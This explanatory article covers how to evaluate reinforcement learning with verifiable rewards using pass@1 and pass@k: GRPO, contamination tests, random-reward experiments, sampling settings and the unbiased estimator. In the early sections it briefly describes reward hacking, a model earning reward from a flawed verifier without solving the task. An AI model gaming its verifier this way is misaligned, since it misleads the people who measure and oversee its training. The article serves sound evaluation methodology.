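# Diagnosing reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards with pass@1 and pass@k

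## What RLVR optimises and what pass@1 and pass@k measure

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known final answer or programming problems with a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, the program (called the verifier) marks every attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models after pretraining. It kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, with a verification function.

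The average reward rises during a successful run, but the rise can have different causes. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Training may instead have only shifted probability mass toward correct answers the model already produced occasionally, without making any new problem solvable. The model may also be reward hacking, which means earning reward from the verifier without doing the intended task. All three can happen in one run, on different problems. Telling them apart requires two more measurements, pass@1 and pass@k, on held-out problems, which are kept out of training and checked for overlap with it.

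### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A complete response, including both the reasoning and the final answer, is called a rollout. The verifier compared the final answer with a reference for mathematics and ran the code against test cases for competition programming.

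Take one question with G rollouts and rewards r_1 to r_G, each 1 or 0. GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. If 4 of 16 rollouts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, including the tokens of any confused detour on the way to a right answer. The optimiser then makes the tokens of positive rollouts more probable and those of negative rollouts less probable. A clipping rule limits the change, and often a penalty also holds the model near a reference copy. The next step samples from the updated model.

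The advantage compares rollouts within a group, so a group whose rollouts all get the same reward provides no learning signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update exactly, setting aside clipping and the penalty. With c correct rollouts out of G, the update is the average direction of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by √(c(G − c))/G. The multiplier is 0.5 when half the rollouts are correct, 0.24 when one in 16 is correct, and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, this happens in 44% of groups at G = 8.

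So the base model, meaning the model before the run, must already succeed sometimes. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several base models for this before training, because a model that never samples a correct answer gives reinforcement learning no signal. RLVR may still be able to add an ability, since updates from other problems change the same parameters. Those updates might raise a problem's success rate from negligible to high enough that its groups start to contain both correct and incorrect answers. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

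Liu and colleagues also found two biases in GRPO's normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. Growing response length is therefore weak evidence of deeper reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions.

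### What the training reward averages over

The training reward at each step is the verifier score averaged over the training problems in the batch and the rollouts for each problem. The rollouts are sampled from the current model at the training temperature and length limit.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms perform gradient ascent on the average of h(q) over the training questions, where q is the probability that a response to a given question is labelled "correct" and h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, h(q) is q itself. It is close to log q for training on filtered correct samples and close to arcsin √q for GRPO. The choice of h changes how the algorithm weighs hard questions against easy ones, but for a sufficiently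 flexible model the optimum is the same under all of them, with all probability on responses labelled correct.

That objective is defined on training questions and their labels, and both limit what the training reward measures. The reward may rise because the model has learned something specific to the training questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through its data, so part of its later reward came from problems it had already trained on. Training settings can also change the reward. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, performance and response length both jumped. Some pipelines discard groups of rollouts that all succeed or all fail, and a reward logged after that filter leaves out those problems.

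The training reward is an average of labels, so it can also differ from correctness. It may contain other terms. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, for example, included an equally weighted format score for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Verifiers make mistakes too. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" (a false negative), and a verifier may accept a wrong response (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, cites language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

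If the verifier accepts wrong responses at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ⁻, a model with true accuracy a earns on average

reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · a

With a false-positive rate ρ⁺ = 0.05 and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ = 0.10, a gain in accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60 raises the reward from 0.39 to 0.56. The verifier's errors shrink the gain but don't reverse it. If accuracy instead stays at 0.40 while the model learns to write wrong answers that pass, raising ρ⁺ from 0.05 to one third, the reward also rises from 0.39 to 0.56. The reward curve therefore can't distinguish the two runs, and GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi note, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. They list one study in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20.

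For this reason, an evaluation needs an independent grader, a stricter check that is never used to compute the training reward. In the definitions below, "correct" means correct according to the independent grader.

### Reliability and coverage

Let p be the probability that one sampled response to a given problem is correct. The problem's pass@1 is p. Its pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct, and since all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k,

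pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@1 and pass@k on a benchmark are the averages of these values over the problems. Because p is unknown, evaluators estimate pass@k from samples. The table applies the formula to five success rates. Three of them, 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, are for example problems that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) uses to illustrate the range of difficulty for Codex, OpenAI's early programming model.

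| Success probability p | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

Pass@1 measures reliability, which is how often the model is right when it answers once. Pass@k at large k measures coverage, which is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k samples. A problem with p = 0.01 has a pass@256 of about 0.92, although a user who asks once will get a wrong answer 99% of the time. With p = 0.0001, all 256 samples are wrong more than 97% of the time. If training raises p from 0.01 to 0.5 on a problem, pass@1 rises by 0.49 but pass@256 rises by only 0.08. Raising p from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to pass@1 and about 0.90 to pass@256.

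A benchmark's pass@k can't be worked out from its pass@1 alone, because it also depends on how success rates vary across problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. The first has a pass@8 of 0.5, and the second has a pass@8 of 0.996. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, interprets a low pass@1 with a high pass@k as a sign that the model can reach correct solutions but gives them too little probability. A shrinking gap between the two is not necessarily a bad sign, since it can mean either that pass@1 rose as the model became more reliable or that pass@k fell.

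Coverage is always measured at a particular k. A language model sampled without truncation gives nearly every string some tiny probability, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Whether a gain looks like a new ability or a shift of probability mass therefore depends on the sampling budget. If training raises the chance that a single sample is correct from 0.0001 to 0.01, the problem looks newly solvable at k = 256, while at k = 100,000 the model seems only to give an old answer more often.

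Guessing can also raise pass@k when k is large. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that many of these papers use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing uniformly at random would give a pass@1 of 0.001 and a pass@256 of about 0.23. Yue and colleagues therefore read a sample of the reasoning by hand. They consider the metric more reliable for programming, where a full set of tests is nearly impossible to pass by luck.

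### Majority voting and best-of-N

Majority voting and best-of-N also use many samples per problem, but both measure how well a system does when it must give a single answer. In majority voting, the system returns the most frequent final answer and is scored on whether that answer is correct. In best-of-N, a selector such as a reward model picks one of N samples. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as best-of-k where the selector is an oracle that knows the tests in advance. Pass@k is therefore an upper bound on the other two scores for the same set of samples.

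Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark with one sample. Choosing among 100 samples by the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%, and choosing with the unit tests, which gives pass@100, raised it to 77.5%. For about a third of the problems, the model had written a working program that the log-probability rule did not select.

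Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30. If the remaining probability is spread over many wrong answers, a vote over enough samples picks the correct one. If one wrong answer has probability 0.40, the vote picks that answer instead, even though pass@k still approaches 1. Training that raises the correct answer to 0.45 and lowers that wrong answer to 0.35 corrects the vote but leaves pass@64 at practically 1. A gain in majority-vote accuracy is therefore not evidence of wider coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and voting brought the trained model to 86.7%. Neither figure shows how many of those problems the base model could have solved in several hundred attempts.

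### How a programming metric became a test of RLVR

Pass@k came from code generation, where repeated sampling was a practical way to get working code. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 for programs translated from pseudocode, and Chen and colleagues made it standard in 2021 with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. *DeepSeekMath* later used it, in a single paragraph, to examine what reinforcement learning had changed. On two mathematics benchmarks, training had raised the majority-vote score, Maj@K, but not Pass@K. The paper concluded that the gain seemed to come from promoting correct responses already among the model's top candidates rather than from better fundamental capabilities. That run used a learned reward model, so it was a precursor of RLVR. The dispute over RLVR itself began in April 2025, when Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtook their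 RLVR-trained versions at large k and argued that current RLVR does not produce new reasoning abilities. In June 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* countered with a theorem that GRPO makes correct chains of reasoning more probable, even though the reward depends only on the final answer, as long as correct chains lead to correct answers more often than faulty chains do. The theorem does not settle whether RLVR expands the set of problems a model can solve, because sound reasoning can become more frequent on problems that the base model already solved.

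## Choosing held-out problems and sampling settings

Pass@1 and pass@k depend on the problems and sampling settings as well as the model, and either choice can determine which of two models scores higher. Evaluators should fix both before they plot any curves, because someone who tries several benchmarks and response limits can easily settle on the combination that gives the expected result. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-tested published comparisons between RLVR models and their base models, and locked the analysis protocol for the main benchmark before drawing any samples.

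### Splitting and deduplicating the problems

Training and held-out sets should be split by problem, so that every version of a problem, such as a translation, a rewording or the same template with new numbers, is in the same set. Otherwise the held-out set partly measures memorization of the training problems.

Deduplication has to cover both the RLVR training set and the pretraining data. Overlap with the RLVR training set helps only the trained model, so it inflates the gain and can make a problem look newly solvable. Overlap with the pretraining data affects both models, since the trained model starts from the base model's parameters. If the base model reproduces a memorized published solution in 30% of its samples, its pass@64 on that problem is already practically 1. Training that raises that rate to 90% adds 0.6 to pass@1 and practically nothing to pass@64, which is the same pattern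 that more reliable reasoning would produce.

Yang used two sets of problems. The first had 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 (500 competition problems that many of these papers use) and half from the training data of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small open RLVR model that Yang also tested. For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems from four other sources and removed any that also appeared in DeepScaleR's training set or the study's other problem sets. This avoids overlap with DeepScaleR's RLVR data but not with pretraining data. The 1,060 problems include AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another American school competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce many problems from both competitions, and DeepSeek-AI built one of the base models in the comparison on that model.

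Problems written after a model's training data ends protect best against pretraining overlap, but they are scarce. AIME supplies 30 problems a year, so each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score. A program can generate unlimited new problems, but only of the kinds its author included. A second held-out set from another distribution, such as logic puzzles for a model trained on competition mathematics, helps show whether a gain is specific to one style of question. Scores for each source should be reported separately, since a pooled average can hide a gain that comes from only one source.

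The problems also need a range of difficulty. Problems that both models nearly always solve or always fail add little or nothing to the difference between them at any k. Differences at large k come mostly from problems with low but nonzero success rates. On Yang's 1,060 problems, the base models had a pass@1 of 0.60 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.74 at 7 billion, which left room for gains.

Evaluators who build a hard set from problems the base model failed must draw new samples for the comparison. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 produces no correct answer in 64 samples about 53% of the time. If the evaluator selects the problem because of those failures and reuses the same samples, the base model's measured pass@64 on it is necessarily zero, although the true value is 0.47. Even a trained model identical to the base model would then appear to improve on it.

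### Testing for contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or solutions appeared in a model's training data. Few developers publish that data in full, so outsiders have to test the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the opening part of each benchmark problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then solved it correctly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

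The table gives the share of problems for which each model, given the first 60% of the text, reproduced the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba specialised for mathematics.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
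| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When given only 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 2.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.0%.

The completion rate depends on how much of the problem the model sees. Given 80% of each problem, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and both it and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of LiveMathBench, presumably because the last few words of a question are often easy to guess. A completion rate therefore means little without a second model and a newer benchmark to compare it with. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, added SimpleQA,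 a set of factual questions outside mathematics, as a control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed fewer of these questions than the Llama model (12.5% against 19.9%), so it isn't better at finishing questions in general. They also found the problem in a later model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which answered 58.2% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025 when given 80% of the text.

The test is most useful for deciding which benchmarks to trust for which models. A model with a low score may still have learned solutions in different words or in another language. Even when the score is high, some correct answers may not be recall, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised.

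### Gains from random rewards

Contamination became central to the debate over RLVR after an experiment showed that random rewards could raise a model's benchmark accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR's training problems, varying only the reward rule. When correct answers were rewarded, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points from 49.4%. When a coin toss decided each reward, it still rose by 21.4 points.

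Other poor rewards worked too. Rewarding any response with a non-empty boxed answer added 13.8 points. Another run used training problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarding only responses that gave that wrong answer added 24.1 points. In the coin-toss run, the expected training reward stayed at 0.5 throughout while held-out pass@1 rose, so the training reward could not reflect learning.

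The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5 models without the mathematical specialisation also gained from several of the spurious rewards, but Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little or got worse. Wu and colleagues reproduced this contrast with random rewards, which clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. The effect also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

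A rise in held-out pass@1 therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the verifier. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a control with spurious rewards and testing several model families. In the MATH-500 experiment, subtracting the control's gain from the 29.1-point gain with correct labels leaves 7.7 points that depended on the labels being correct. This is only a rough estimate, because the two runs may reach some of the same improvements in different ways.

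### Three explanations for the random-reward gains

Researchers disagree about what the random updates amplify. Wu and colleagues argue that they amplify memorised answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 or 10 steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 samples from the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's internals, with the hypothesis that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

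The arithmetic experiment is limited evidence because its problems differ from MATH-500 in more than age. They contain no worded question, and their answers are often long decimals. The experiment also needed a continuous score for how close the answer was, instead of the usual right-or-wrong reward. Any of these differences might explain why random rewards stopped helping. The drop from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 comes from a closer comparison because the two exams share a format, but each has only 30 problems.

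Shao and colleagues first pointed instead to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code, even when it cannot run it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses did this, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with spurious rewards, the share using code was about 90% or higher. Asking for Python in the prompt raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training.

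By their figures, more frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. The starting score of 49.4% is the average of the 65% of responses that used code, which were 60.9% accurate, and the 35% that didn't, which were 28.0% accurate. If every response used code and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise by 11.5 points to 60.9%, but random rewards added 21.4 points. More code doesn't explain the gains in every model either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) notes that Shao and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in the general Qwen2.5 base model to a shift from code to ordinary language.

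The February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper leads with an explanation based on GRPO's clipping rule. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes should cancel on average. Clipping blocks further increases once the probability exceeds 1 + ε times its old value, and further decreases once it falls below 1 − ε times its old value. If ε = 0.2 and a token's old probability is 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never takes effect, while the lower one blocks some of the downward pushes. The average push is therefore upward, and tokens that were already probable become more probable. For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability mostly stays between them, where the pushes cancel.

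This calculation comes from Wu and colleagues, who use it to support their account of memorisation. Clipping and contamination are therefore compatible explanations. Clipping explains why random updates have a direction, and either memorised solutions or a useful style of reasoning could explain why that direction raises the score.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives contamination a smaller role, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs. It also argues that its training problems were clean because the datasets are not among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. This does not address the main objection, since Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test problems. The list also can't rule out copies in text collected from the web.

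Results from other models are stronger evidence against a purely Qwen-specific explanation. *Mirage or Method?* found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, though not on its other tasks. In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* reported training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The strings contained no real question, so the effect of training could not have depended on the models recognising one, although they may still have recalled answers at test time.

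Gupta and Joshi's 2026 survey treats the cause of the random-reward gain as an open question. There is good evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated for Qwen2.5, but it doesn't establish that contamination explains all of the gain. Under any of the three explanations, an evaluator needs to test on newer problems, include another model family and, where compute allows, run a random-reward control.

### Weak baselines and unequal budgets

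A measured gain also depends on the base model's score. Base models have not learned to follow a fixed conversation format, so an unsuitable prompt can make them score well below their ability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 51.0% on MATH-500. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised this to 75.4%, with no change to the model. About 20% of the model's ordinary responses ended in repetition, which can stop it from giving a final answer. Fixing the repetition would raise accuracy without improving the model's mathematics, and could explain part of the random-reward gain that code reasoning does not. The same study nevertheless found that RLVR on a single problem produced gains beyond those from a format reward or a worked example.

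*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's follow-up to the random-reward paper, reported that a meaningless prompt of Latin-style placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's, substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only raised its score to what the untrained model gets without the template. Shao and colleagues reply that their findings hold under several prompts, although the size of a gain still depends on the baseline.

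Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official releases and standardised evaluations. They argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, training should at least beat putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Evaluations should therefore report two scores for the base model. One uses the same prompt as the trained model and measures the change under that prompt. The other uses the best prompt found for the base model and measures what training adds beyond prompting. The search for that prompt should use separate development problems, because picking the highest of many noisy scores on the test set would inflate the baseline.

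Unequal sampling budgets can make a model appear to improve when it has not. If a model solves every problem with probability 0.3, its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@8 is 0.94. Comparing a trained model's pass@8 with the base model's pass@1 would show a gain of 64 points even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues describe such mismatches as a recurring pattern in the literature, with RLVR models scored at a large k and base models at k = 1 or 5.

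Tu and colleagues also re-ran published RLVR models under one standard procedure. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and DeepScaleR-1.5B from 43.1% to 38.5%, but one Nvidia model rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on AMC 2023. These changes show that absolute scores depend heavily on the evaluation procedure. The comparison covers only trained models, so it doesn't measure how much gains over base models shrink. Tu and colleagues also say that averaging over 64 samples inflated the reported score of STILL-3-1.5B relative to pass@1. This is doubtful, because an average of 64 single-sample scores is an estimate of pass@1 with less noise. A difference in prompt, decoding or dataset version is a more likely cause.

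### Temperature and top-p

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the sampler usually modifies these probabilities before choosing one. Temperature T replaces each probability p_i with

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values concentrate them on the most likely tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token. Every response to a problem is then the same, so pass@k equals pass@1 for any k. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

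Temperature and top-p together can make a solution unreachable. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and only the second leads to a correct solution. Temperature is usually applied first, and at T = 0.6 it changes these probabilities to about 0.975 and 0.025. Top-p of 0.95 then removes the second token. The model would have chosen that token in one of ten attempts under unmodified sampling, but now it never does, however many samples the evaluator draws. Yang used these same values. If a model fails to solve a problem at such settings, the result applies only to the model with that sampler.

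Equal settings may also affect the two models unequally. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and training raises the first token's probability from 0.90 to 0.96. At T = 1 and top-p = 0.95, the base model keeps both tokens while the trained model keeps only the first. Training only made the second path less likely, but top-p removes it entirely, which lowers the trained model's pass@k at large k. Repeating the comparison at T = 1 without top-p is therefore useful for questions about coverage. A short temperature sweep, with each model's temperature chosen on development problems, can check whether the result depends on a setting that favors one model. All k samples behind a pass@k estimate should share one temperature, since the formula assumes that they have the same success probability.

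### How the response limit changed a verdict

Evaluators cap the length of each response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer or less focused reasoning than their RLVR versions, so a tight cap tends to lower their scores more.

Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B against its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the pool of 1,000 problems at three limits. Each difference in the table is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's. A crossover occurs when the trained model leads at small k and trails at larger k. Yang counts a crossover as supported only if a confidence band for this difference, covering every k at once, lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

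| Response limit | Base responses cut off | DeepScaleR responses cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at the largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | +0.191 | +0.005 (k = 64) | None |
| 16k tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | +0.083 | −0.011 (k = 256) | Visible at k = 27, unsupported |
| 32k tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | +0.076 | −0.015 (k = 64) | Visible at k = 15, supported |

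With an 8k-token limit, DeepScaleR appears to have gained 19 points of pass@1 without losing any coverage. Doubling the limit removes more than half of that gain, and at 32k the base model overtakes DeepScaleR. The gain at 8k is still real for someone who must work under that limit, since finishing sooner is useful, but it does not show that the trained model is better at mathematics by the same amount.

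The 16k row used 256 samples per problem and the others used 64, so the rows differ in precision as well as token limit. On 500 new problems at 16k, DeepScaleR stayed ahead through k = 64. The 32k result is also weakened because half the problems came from DeepScaleR's own training data, and neither half of the pool supports a crossover on its own. The 1,060 deduplicated problems give firmer evidence, with a supported crossover at 32k tokens, where DeepScaleR led by 0.076 at k = 1 and trailed by 0.020 at k = 128.

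On those problems the cap still cut off 7.8% of the base model's responses and 0.7% of DeepScaleR's. Yang checked how much this could matter by relabelling some of the base model's unfinished failures as correct. The crossover remained even with 83% of them relabelled. Relabelling increases the base model's lead at large k, so this check mainly tests whether DeepScaleR's lead at small k is real.

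A cap on response length can also make a model appear to have gained new abilities. At 8k tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model for two other RLVR models, failed to finish 78.4% of its responses. One of those trained models scored 0.262 higher than the base at pass@1 and 0.381 higher at pass@128. Much of this lead may come from the trained model learning to end its responses, although a lead that grows with k would normally suggest that training had made more problems solvable.

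A tight token cap can hurt RLVR models more than their base model. On programming problems, the RLVR models DeepScaleR and ProRL had a higher pass@1 than their base model with a cap of 8k tokens. At 2k, the cap cut off 50% of the base model's responses and between 61% and 82% of the RLVR models' responses, and both RLVR models had a lower pass@k than the base model at every k up to 64.

The length limit should therefore be high enough that few responses from either model reach it. Dropping unfinished responses from the score would bias the sample toward easier problems, because harder problems tend to produce longer responses. If some responses are still truncated, evaluators can score them all as wrong, then all as correct, and check whether the conclusion holds across the resulting range of scores.

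### Settings to fix and report

The main comparison should use the same settings for both models, with results from the base model's best prompt and the temperature sweep shown separately. Even with the same settings, a single run on a small benchmark is unreliable. Tu and colleagues report that the random seed and decoding settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points. They recommend using at least three seeds and reporting confidence intervals.

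| Setting | Fix for both models | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Same problems and wording | Sources, dates, deduplication method and separate scores for each source |
| Prompt | Same template and number of worked examples | Full text, including any system prompt |
| Sampling | Same temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) | All values, plus any sweep |
| Response limit | Same limit in tokens | Share of responses cut off, for each model |
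| Budget | Same number of samples per problem and same values of k | Samples per problem and largest k |
| Grading | Same independent grader and rule for extracting answers | Grader version and treatment of unfinished responses |
| Computation | Same inference software and hardware settings | Software versions, seeds and variation between runs |

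## Estimating pass@k and comparing two models

After fixing the problems and settings, an evaluator draws n samples per problem from a model, and the independent grader marks c of them correct. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw k samples and record whether any is correct. This gives only a 0 or a 1 for each problem, and a new batch can easily reverse that result. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 samples per problem and used the same samples to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

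### The unbiased estimator

Suppose the evaluator picks k of the n recorded samples at random, without picking any sample twice. There are C(n, k) possible groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A group contains no correct answer only if all k samples come from the n − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The share of groups with at least one correct answer is the estimate for that problem:

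estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group of k contains a correct answer, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark's estimate is the average over problems.

With n = 16, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 1,820 groups of four, and 1,001 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations approaches the true pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Each group of k samples consists of k independent attempts, so the probability that it contains a correct answer is pass@k. The estimator averages over all the groups, and an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased even when the groups overlap.

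The binomial coefficients are very large at n = 200, so Chen and colleagues cancel terms and multiply the remaining factors one at a time. The probability that all k samples fail is the product of (1 − k/j) for j from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, this is (1 − 4/15)(1 − 4/16) = 0.55.

The "plug-in" estimate, which puts the observed success rate c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, is too low on average. For the same counts, it gives 1 − (14/16)^4 = 0.414 instead of 0.45. It corresponds to drawing the k samples with replacement, so one wrong answer can fill several of the k places. The estimate is biased because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. Underestimating p raises the calculated failure probability by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it, so the errors don't cancel.

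Suppose a model's true success probability is 0.125, so its true pass@4 is 0.414. The plug-in estimate averages 0.383 with 16 samples and 0.406 with 64, so a model sampled 64 times would appear about 2 points better on average than an identical model sampled 16 times. Chen and colleagues found that this underestimate did not fully disappear even when the number of samples, n, was more than five times k. Using equal sample counts doesn't solve the problem, because the bias depends on the success rate and so differs between a base model and its trained version. The bias is especially large when k is close to n. If a model solves a problem once in 256 samples, the plug-in estimate of pass@256 is 0.63, while the unbiased estimate is 1.

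Both formulas assume that the n samples are independent attempts at the same problem. Returning cached responses or reusing a random seed breaks this assumption. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations of programming agents for a different error, which is using the number of test cases run on one submitted program as n. Passing 14 of 16 tests is not evidence of how likely a second attempt is to succeed.

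### Why k cannot exceed the number of samples

The estimator needs n to be at least k, since 16 samples can't contain a group of 64. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k. This is because the expected value of any estimate calculated from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p.

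At k = n there is only one group, and the estimate for each problem is again 0 or 1. Drawing more than k samples makes the estimate less variable. If exactly one of a problem's n samples is correct, its estimate is k/n. For k = 64, that is 1 with 64 samples and 0.25 with 256. Walder and Karkhanis show that for large n the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n.

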